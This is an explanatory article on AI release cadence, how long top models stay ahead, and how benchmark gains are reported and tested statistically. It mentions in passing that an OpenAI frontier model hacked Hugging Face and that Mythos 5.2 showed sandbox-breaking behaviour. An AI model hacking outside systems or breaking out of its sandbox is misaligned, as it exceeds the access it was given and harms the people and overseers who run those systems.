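# Is the AI in use always already outdated? Release cadence and the measured pace of improvement

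## What does "the worst AI you will ever use" claim?

General AI models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and behind the agents that now write software and carry out long computer tasks on their own. Their developers release new ones so often that "the AI you are using today is the worst AI you will ever use" has become a stock remark. People use it as advice, as a forecast, or as both at once, and how true it is depends largely on which forecast they mean.

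The best-known version of the claim comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, whose book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) gives four rules for working with AI. Stanford Seed (2024), an institute at Stanford's business school, listed them: always invite AI to the table (try it on everything), be the human in the loop, treat the AI like a person and tell it what kind of person to be, and "assume this is the worst AI you will ever use".

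Mollick aimed the last rule at people who give up early. For example, a teacher who gets a bad quiz from a chatbot might decide that AI can't write quizzes and never find out when it can. Mollick writes that a reader who accepts the rule can "view AI's limitations as transient". In July 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog, he advised people and organisations to keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI almost manages but cannot yet do, and to retest them whenever a new model arrives. His example at the time was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery. On the Stanford podcast, he made the same argument about startups. He said they were building elaborate software around the weaknesses of current models, such as tools that look up documents and feed them to the model, and asked why anyone would call that a bet on the future.

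None of this commits Mollick to a date. Some of his readers go further. The online note *Worst AI Principle* recommends designing work on the assumption that the next version will fix today's specific weaknesses. That is much riskier than retrying a failed task every few months, which takes an hour and is worthwhile even if most retries fail. A workflow that depends on a fix in the next version breaks if the fix does not come.

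Still, the rule rests on a forecast, and it would be poor advice if AI stopped improving. Mollick closes the book with four possible futures, which *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* lists as no further growth in AI, slow growth, exponential growth, and a "machine god" that ends human dominance. In a webinar that Knowledge at Wharton summarised, he called the first and last unlikely and asked readers to concentrate on the middle two.

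OpenAI executives have made the stronger version of the remark. In a talk at Stanford, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), chief executive Sam Altman called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again", and added "by a lot". He was answering a question about how much money the company was burning, and defending its policy of releasing imperfect products early so that society could adjust to them. The Decoder reported that in the same talk he predicted GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, and GPT-6 a lot smarter than GPT-5. A year later OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, told Lenny's Podcast, in *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025), that today's model is the worst "you will ever use for the rest of your life". According to Lenny's Newsletter, his practical advice was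 to build for abilities that are just emerging and not to spend much effort working around current limits.

Both men had the next model to sell. They also knew more than outsiders about what was coming, so their confidence is some evidence, but it can't replace measurements. The small differences in wording matter too, because Altman's phrase "have to" use is about which models are available, while Weil and Mollick spoke of what people will use.

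### Models, versions and tests

A model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developer has it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and adjusts the weights after each attempt to make the right token more likely. The finished model contains the weights but no copy of the text, as the writer Derek Sivers recorded in his notes on Mollick's book.

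Next, in post-training, the developer adjusts the model again using examples of good answers, rewards for solutions that pass a check, and training on what to refuse. The second International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026, found that improvements increasingly come from this stage. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as refinement for specific tasks after the main training, and the passage reproduced in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026) also includes techniques that let a model use more computing power. A developer can therefore release a better model without repeating the expensive first stage.

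Once the developer is satisfied, it freezes the weights and sells access to the result as a named version. The version does not learn from its users or wear out. ChatGPT, however, is a service, and OpenAI can change the version behind it at any time.

A developer can make several versions of one trained base by post-training it in different ways or putting different safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives an example from November 9, in which both versions are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) adds that when the safeguards block a request to Fable, an earlier, weaker Opus model answers it. Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2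 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are the strongest models open to the public in December 2026.

Most leading models are now reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before answering. Mollick told Sana Labs that these models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, suddenly made AI much better at tasks it had been bad at, whereas most progress had been a steady widening of its abilities. Reasoning models also introduced the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model may use for one answer. The same version can perform like two different models at its highest and lowest settings.

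A model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and can run many copies of it at once. According to Mediasat, an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, with more than 1,000 subagents writing, testing and reviewing code for eight days. A similar team of subagents took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which had taken an earlier research version of Claude 11 days. The new model accounts for the whole speedup only if the earlier one had as many agents and the same tools.

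Developers and outside testers compare versions using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The results depend heavily on which benchmark they use. Mediasat reports that on Anthropic's own test of finding software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more than Opus 5.5, the company's model for everyday work, and 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1. By these figures, Opus 5.5 found about 4% more than Mythos 5.1, although the Mythos line is supposedly stronger. According to a footnote to the announcement, Mythos 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other tests of the same skill.

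### Four claims in one saying

Someone who repeats the saying may mean any of these:

- **(a)** The best model available later will be at least as good as the best one today.
- **(b)** The product a person uses will not get worse.
- **(c)** A rival's model, or an internal model that the maker has not released, already surpasses the released version.
- **(d)** The difference is large enough to matter for a given use.

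Claim (a) is weaker than it sounds, because it would stay true even if all progress stopped tomorrow. A model version does not wear out, so the best available model cannot get worse as long as its maker keeps offering it. The claim would be false if, at some later date, no available model matched today's best on the same tasks with comparable harness and effort. That could happen only if someone withdrew the best model and no equal replaced it.

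Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report, quotes the notice telling users that new sessions would run on their default model or on the older Opus 4.8. This goes against (a) from one day to the next, at least for tasks on which Fable 5 led the field, but not over five months. By November Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2, which performs much better than any earlier Anthropic model, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. It therefore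 makes sense to read (a) as a claim about months or years.

Claim (b) is much easier to refute than (a), because it covers every product and every user. A single case in which the same product gives worse results on the same requests refutes it, and the June suspension is one. But (b) can also fail on a day when the best available model has just improved. Suppose someone moved from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first at high effort, but below GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. OpenAI's software made the choice for users who did not pay to choose, or did not know that they should. Mollick complained, in a post that Willison preserved, that these users sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within one conversation. Claim (a) held in this case, because the top score in the ranking had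 risen. But (b) failed, at least on average, on requests that the software handled at minimal effort. The failure is only on average because the ranking pools many tests, and an easy question may come out the same with either model.

This example doesn't contradict Altman's remark, because GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4, and anyone willing to pay could avoid using GPT-5 at minimal effort. In practice, few people look for the best model. In December 2023, Mollick reported that almost everyone in his audiences raised a hand when he asked who had used the free ChatGPT, but almost no one did when he asked about GPT-4.

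Mollick has made claim (c) as well. Analytics Vidhya's *Co-intelligence* reports him saying that every model in use is already obsolete, and its author adds that the labs are probably testing the next one. To refute (c) for a particular version, one would have to find a date after its release when nothing better existed anywhere. Outsiders can check whether a better model had been released, and sometimes none had. In February 2024, Mollick himself wrote that GPT-4 had dominated for well over a year and that no other model had come particularly close. But outsiders cannot rule out a better unreleased model, because a company need not disclose what it has trained. They can confirm (c) only when a company reveals such a model. Anthropic did so in early April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a strictly limited group two months before the public got Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*,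 an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

That release also made companies' access to AI less equal. In 2024 Mollick liked to tell audiences at firms such as Goldman Sachs that any child in Mozambique had better AI than they were using in-house, since companies had no secretly better models. That was a fair description of the companies that buy AI, but it no longer is, because an organisation with access to Mythos has a model without the restrictions that everyone else works under. Whether (a) holds can therefore depend on who is asking and when.

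Claim (d) has no general answer, but it can be refuted for a particular use if people do the same work with the old and new versions and find no difference worth the price and trouble of switching. A benchmark lead does not settle the question. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on nearly every test Anthropic ran, yet the company still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and knowledge work. Price and speed may explain part of that advice, but it would be an odd recommendation if the gap made much difference to ordinary work.

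How much newer models help can vary widely between tasks, even for one person. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (June 2026), Mollick described making his next book. Building the previous book's website from ready-made templates had taken him hours. This time he gave a coding agent running Opus 4.8 a few instructions and a copy of the book, asked for some changes, and had a site he loved within minutes. But he drafted every chapter himself, partly because readers were paying for his views in his voice, and partly because AI still did not write well at that length after two more years of new models.

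## How often do new leading models appear, and how long does each stay best?

Opus 4.8, the model that built Mollick's website, had been Anthropic's best public model for only twelve days when Fable 5 overtook it on June 9, 2026. Gaps that short make it seem as if something better arrives every week or two. Published counts range from a new model every four days to a new leader every seven or eight weeks, because some include everything the big developers release, some only one developer's flagships, and some only the models that beat all earlier ones. Only the last kind of count measures how often the best available AI improves, which is the subject of claim (a).

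### What goes into a count

The largest count, 223 releases by ten labs between June 2018 and July 2026, comes from Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026). The report is machine-generated from a public tracker, so it is more useful as a lead than as a measurement. The yearly totals rise from 21 in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, with another 55 in the first seven months of 2026, or about one every four days. The tracker excludes image and audio models, research checkpoints and adaptations of existing models, but includes a lab's other public language models whether or not they are its best, and OpenAI alone has 63 entries.

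Counting releases across many developers shortens the average gap between them, even when no developer speeds up. If ten labs each release a model every 40 days, a new model appears every four days on average. Counting each size of a model separately has a similar effect. According to the research group Epoch AI, on July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. That is four new models if each version counts separately, or two launches if the versions are grouped. None of the four models set a record.

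Counting effort settings as separate models can inflate a count further. In a table that Epoch AI published with its figures on how long models lead, Claude Opus 4.6 appears in at least five rows because testers ran it with different limits on how long it could think. All five rows show the same overall score.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) used a narrower rule and counted 67 flagship releases by seven labs from March 2023 to July 2026, treating a lab's same-day launches as one release. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025, and 8 in 2026. Much of that fall comes from more labs releasing flagships, so Segreto warns against extending the trend to predict a new flagship every day by about 2029. In 2026 the average gap was 29 days at Anthropic and 35 at OpenAI, and no single lab was close to daily releases.

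SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) has the strictest of these counts, with 44 major releases by five labs from early 2023 to June 2026. It lists 11 for OpenAI, while Keenable's longer list has 63. SwiftAlerts left out point releases (small updates with names like 4.1 or 4.2), but it counted GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which look a lot like point releases. At the other extreme, the vendor DemandSphere was tracking 121 models from 23 providers in October 2026, excluding image generators and other specialised models.

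Nobody has a firm rule for what makes a flagship. The *visual reference for frontier large language models* separates new models from updates mainly by how developers describe and market them, but those labels can mislead. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was nominally a mid-size model, yet it came out 55 days after the larger Opus 4.1 and scored higher on Epoch's index. *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy* remarked at the time that Anthropic seemed to be cannibalising its own flagships. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line, likewise outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026, so anyone counting only Pro models would have missed it.

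Even a developer's own log can be a poor guide to when leading models appear. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists a March 2026 update that made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe", but not the April launch of GPT-5.5, which set a record.

### How long the best model stays best

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and checks which releases scored higher than all earlier ones. It found that GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder.

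In Epoch AI's table, based on its data of September 1, 2026, 13 reasoning models set a record on release, from o1-mini on September 12, 2024 to Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The 12 intervals between them span 635 days, an average of about 53 days each. The shortest was 16 days, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and the longest was 104 days, after o1.

Records did come closer together over that period. The first six intervals average 65 days and the last six average 41. But most of the difference comes from two long waits at the start, and without them the early intervals average 48 days. The change is modest compared with Keenable's fourfold rise in releases between 2023 and 2025.

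Some records were also set by very small margins. o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point on the index, and OpenAI describes it in its notes as the same underlying model, designed to think longer. Without o3-pro, the average interval between records would be 58 days. It is unclear whether Fable 5 took the lead at all. It leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 to 161.7 in the September table, but trails by 161.0 to 161.3 in the table behind Epoch's figures on time at the top. The uncertainty ranges around these scores are several points wide.

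The September table only partly supports The Decoder's view that the short stays at the top show competition has become much fiercer. The table also contains 17 changes of lead since GPT-4, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another. Over the 635 days between o1-mini and Fable 5, Google held the lead for 39 days and OpenAI for the rest. A customer who always used OpenAI's strongest model would have had the top-scoring model for about 94% of that time.

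All of these leads are over other released models. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but Epoch's data list its publication date as December 20, 2024, three days after the date they list for o1's release. If the December version was already as good as the April one, o1 led all existing models, released or not, for three days rather than three months. This is an example of claim (c), that a better unreleased model usually exists, and in this case OpenAI had said so publicly.

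Fable 5's stay at the top was long by recent standards. By September 1, after 84 days, no model had passed it in Epoch's data, even though OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic had released Opus 5 in the meantime. Nobody could use Fable 5 for part of that time because of the June suspension, so a model can lead the index while it is not on sale.

### Did only OpenAI and Anthropic speed up?

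On June 19, 2026, Mollick wrote that if AI could help improve AI, even in a very limited way, labs should be shipping models and products faster. He thought this was visible at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab. SwiftAlerts plotted the model releases and largely agreed. By its count, Anthropic had roughly tripled the number of models it released each year and OpenAI had more than doubled its number, while Google's rate had stayed flat until a burst of releases in spring 2026.

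The result depends on how releases are counted. A different test uses Epoch's release dates to count the days on which each developer released at least one model that Epoch scored, in the year before Mollick's post and the year before that.

| Developer | Year to June 19, 2025 | Year to June 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 9 |
| Google | 12 | 7 |
| xAI | 2 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 |
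| DeepSeek | 4 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 10 |
| Moonshot | 0 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 5 |

Mollick was right about Anthropic, whose releases more than doubled. OpenAI's pace shows no change. It looks faster in SwiftAlerts' and Segreto's counts because they include only flagships, and many of OpenAI's 2024 releases were small models or updates to GPT-4o. Google did slow down, as Mollick suggested, but xAI and three Chinese developers sped up. The Chinese increase is probably smaller than it looks, because Epoch scores only some models, and its choice of models may partly explain the zeros. Even so, Mollick's "not for any other labs" is too strong. This test covers only models, whereas Mollick was also talking about products and harnesses.

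Meta's releases show why these counts are worth checking. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both wrote in mid-2026 that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch dates Meta's Muse Spark to April 8, 2026, and two updates came out by early August. Muse Spark was well behind the leading models, but so was Llama 4, which SwiftAlerts counted.

The pattern that Mollick saw did not last long. Between his post and August 13, OpenAI had one launch day in Epoch's table, while Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had two each. The dated flagships of the three leading developers over the past year or so are these:

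| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 (Apr 23) | Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9) | – |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3) | Opus 5 (Jul 24) | – |
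| Oct–early Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | Gemini 4 Argon (Oct 13), Gemini 4 Neon (Nov 19) |

Between those dates OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon. The November dates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's own notes, and from Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*.

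OpenAI has released flagship models less often since the spring. It released one every 40 days on average from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and one every 52 days from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, counting GPT-6.1 Sol. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace. The slowdown was partly deliberate. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, OpenAI had decided in August to slow its development of frontier models after one of them hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Engadget thought GPT-6 Astra might be OpenAI's last major model for a while, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed eleven weeks later.

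Anthropic's releases still appear to be speeding up, from a new top model every 49 days between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 to one every 38 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. But Anthropic now has two model lines near the top instead of one. Fable alone has had a new version about every eleven weeks, while Opus had one about every nine weeks before Fable existed. The extra releases are still meaningful, because in the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1, supposedly the stronger model, on nearly every test.

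Google went almost eight months without a new top model, then released three Gemini 4 models to paying customers in about five weeks. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Google had planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro but moved on to Gemini 4 instead. Argon's release date depends on whether limited access counts. Google announced it around September 30 and gave it first to governments and trusted partners. Developers and subscribers got it on October 13, the date of chief executive Sundar Pichai's post in Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

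### Why more releases need not mean faster progress

If a developer improves its models at a constant rate, releasing them monthly instead of twice a year makes each step a sixth of the size, but users gain just as much over the year. They benefit from getting some improvements sooner, but progress is no faster. Frequent releases also produce more records, because each small improvement is a new high. The recent leaders fit this description to some extent. The Decoder notes that the lead now changes more often, but by smaller jumps, than it did at the time of GPT-4 or the first reasoning models.

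Small steps cost little when a developer can keep post-training an existing base or sell one model in several forms. A tracker could reasonably list both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, although they share one underlying model. OpenAI adjusted the tone or style of its Instant models several times in the first half of 2026, with a release note for each change. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of research and large investments in pre-training, the expensive first stage. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A plain count of releases gives it the same weight as GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI added on October 26.

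Many releases do not aim to set a capability record. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reports that Google presented Gemini 4 Neon as roughly equal to or better than Gemini 4 Carbon, but three times as fast and 60% cheaper. Gains in speed and price are real progress for paying users, but a capability index mostly doesn't capture them. New versions often improve capability as well as speed or price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

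Competition also affects release timing. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and OpenAI responded 23 days later with GPT-5.2. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'*, Altman had paused less important projects and moved teams onto the model. The extra staff may have made GPT-5.2 better, but 23 days is too short to develop a frontier model from scratch, so most of the work must already have been under way. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 on the same day. That could be chance, given how many launches there are, but a company with a nearly finished model has an obvious reason not to let a rival's launch get all the attention that week.

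Developers also hold models back. Anthropic did this with Mythos because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The jump that the public saw in June had therefore happened inside Anthropic by early April at the latest. Release dates depend on when companies decide to sell, so they can move by months in either direction without any change in the research.

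This is why a rising cadence is weak evidence for Mollick's idea that AI is speeding up its own development. SwiftAlerts concedes that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same rise. Segreto adds that part of the recent speed-up came from labs no longer saving everything for one big annual launch. Labs can make that change only once, so any further halving of the gap between releases would need another cause, such as faster training runs or research done by AI alone.

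## How are a new version's gains reported, and when is a gain real?

The first evidence that a new version is better usually comes from the company that sells it. The company publishes an announcement, often with a table of benchmark scores, and a system card, which is a longer report on the model's abilities and risks. A system card can include unfavourable findings. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic raised from very low to low its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour. But the company still chooses what to test and how.

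### What Anthropic compared at the launch of Fable 5.2

Anthropic's launch table of November 2026 has 14 benchmarks and five models: Fable 5.2, its predecessor Fable 5.1, the cheaper Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 leads on 13 of the 14, although one of those, a test of knowledge work, has a second score on which Opus 5.5 wins. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the remaining benchmark, which covers business workflows. The size of the gain depends heavily on which older model it is measured from, as six of the rows show:

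| Benchmark | Task | Fable 5.2 | Points above Fable 5.1 | Points above Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changing open-source code | 49.1% | 16.7 | 3.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 74.6% | 22.0 | 15.9 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 89.3% | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| RoboDojo Sim | Controlling a simulated robot | 64.9% | 37.3 | 25.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance jobs | 41.3% | 23.4 | 20.0 |
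| Chartography | Reading charts | 73.4% | 28.6 | 9.0 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the median gain is 14.1 points over Fable 5.1 but 8.5 over Opus 5.5. The smaller figure is more useful to anyone who was already using Anthropic's best model, which was Opus 5.5 on most tests.

The comparison with rivals is patchier. Gemini 4 Carbon has no score in seven rows and GPT-6 Astra has none in three. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61%, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores come from different tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable 5.2 at the Xhigh setting. The OpenAI column was out of date within eight days, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

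Vonk (2026) points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that the cybersecurity and biology scores in the Fable column belong to Mythos 5.2, not to the version with strict safeguards that ordinary users get. Vonk also writes that all 14 rows are Anthropic's own measurements. That may be right, but the footnotes mark only the robot test as run by Anthropic itself, and refer readers to the system card for the methods.

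The system card also has many results that Anthropic left out of the launch table. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists most of them in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and many show little progress. Fable 5.2 scored 67.6% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5, and 60% against 58% on CursorBench. On a few tests it scored lower than Opus 5.5. Anthropic wasn't hiding these results, but a company that picks tests for its table after seeing the scores will tend to pick the ones that went well. The median gain in the table will then be larger than the median gain across all the tests it ran.

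The selection of benchmarks also changes from one launch to the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic claimed the best results for Fable 5 on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested. The reference site Agentpedia lists eight tests from that launch's system card. None of them appears in the same form in the November table, which has newer editions of some and omits the others. Developers have good reasons to replace old tests, but the changes mean that readers can't compare the two tables to measure five months of progress.

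OpenAI instead reported one of its main results for GPT-6.2 Astra as a gain over GPT-6 Astra together with a fall in cost. Anthropic's launch table has no costs, and most of its scores come from each model's highest available effort, so it shows what the models can do when cost doesn't matter. Customers can also see from OpenAI's two numbers what they get for their money. Anthropic did make one such comparison in its announcement. Vonk quotes it as writing that Fable 5.2 at High effort about equals the best FrontierCode result of Opus 5.5 "for roughly half the cost per task".

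Independent tests before release are rarer, and they may not cover the model that customers get. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (a research group that measures AI abilities) tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before release. Their tests mostly concerned safety. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

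### One model, several scores

A benchmark score depends on the whole set-up: the model, its harness, its effort setting, its safeguards and the scoring rule. In each row below, the underlying model stays the same and only one part of the set-up changes.

| Model | Benchmark | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Effort, High to Xhigh | 45.3% to 49.1% |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | FrontierCode Diamond | Effort, low to max | 11.5% to 30.9% |
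| Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness to developer's own | 79% to 97.7% |
| Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Lighter safeguards to strict ones | 88.0% to 84.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1 | Strict scoring to partial credit | 55% to 89% |

The change in effort makes a difference of 3.8 points on FrontierCode 2.0, slightly more than Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5. At High effort, Fable 5.2 has no lead. The effect was much larger on Diamond, a subset of the benchmark's earlier edition. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June system card, reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond and the older Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. At low effort, the new model family would have scored below Opus 4.8.

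More effort doesn't always improve a model's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 first listed max effort as the model's best setting on Vending-Bench, a test where the model runs a simulated vending business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to high effort. The same update fixed figures in three sections that were labeled Mythos instead of Fable. These errors were small, but anyone who copied the numbers on the first day would have mislabeled some of them.

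The harness can even change which model scores highest. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the model has to work out for itself. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record of 79% with the standard harness, which is the same for everyone. With harnesses that the developers had built for their own models, Fable 5.2 reached 97.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 98.6%. Comparing the 79% with the 98.6% would make Anthropic look far behind, but most of that gap comes from the software around the model.

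Safeguards matter because a tester has to decide how to score tasks the model refuses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in 20.9% of trials, by Agentpedia's figures, and Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks in Fable 5's place, and that Artificial Analysis counted those answers as Fable 5's. Vals AI, another independent tester, published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted refusals against the model. Scores with substitute answers are closer to what a customer gets, but scores without them are a better measure of progress in the model itself.

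Partial credit has the largest effect in the table. Anthropic's launch table gives Fable 5.2's OSWorld score as 89%, which includes credit for half-finished tasks. The score is 55% if only finished tasks count. The gain over Opus 5.5 is about two points under either rule, so partial credit makes the model look more capable without making the improvement look bigger.

A model can also score higher if it gets several attempts at each task. If it solves a task on half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@5 is the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts succeeds. The difference can be large on tasks that the model solves occasionally, and it is zero on tasks that it always or never solves. Pass@5 is a fair measure for someone who can easily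 check which of five answers works, such as a programmer with good automatic tests. For most other users, pass@1 is closer to what they experience.

This extra computation costs money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its top score of 65 on Artificial Analysis's index. The model generated almost four times as much text as the median model. Mowshowitz gives its score at high effort as 62. He also attributes its gain over Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench, from 42.5% to 51.4%, essentially to spending more.

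Scores at the highest effort are reasonable evidence for claim (a), that the best available model keeps getting better, as long as both models are tested under the same conditions. They are much weaker evidence for claim (d), that the difference matters for a given use, because few people will wait 45 minutes for an answer. A user deciding whether to switch needs both versions tested in the harness they use, at the same effort or the same cost.

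### How big does a gain have to be?

Even with identical set-ups, a new version can score higher by luck. Suppose a model passes a share p of n tasks. If the tasks are like a random sample of the work that the benchmark represents, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is roughly how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

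When two models are compared, the uncertainty in both scores affects the difference between them. If both models score around 80% and each takes its own random set of 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.8 points for each score and √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, for the difference. The new version then has to score about five points higher before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

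Most comparisons are more precise than this because both models run on the same tasks. A difficult set of tasks lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out in the difference. Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the result. If the new version solves 30 tasks that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved, the gain is 10 tasks out of 500, or 2 points. Its standard error is about √(30 + 20)/500, or 1.4 points, a little over half the earlier figure. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 4.8.

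A split of 30 to 20 is not yet convincing. If the two models were equally good, each of the 50 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would come up about one time in five. A split of 35 to 15 would be much stronger evidence, since one at least that uneven would come up less than one time in a hundred. This calculation requires knowing which tasks each model passed, and launch tables don't include that.

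Models also give different answers when they take the same test twice, because software picks each token partly at random and agents can take different steps. Imagine that a model always solves 350 of the 500 tasks, never solves 50 and solves the other 100 half the time. It averages 80%. If it takes the test twice, its results will differ on about 50 tasks, as many as in the example above. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a "gain" of 2 points between two runs of the same model would not be unusual.

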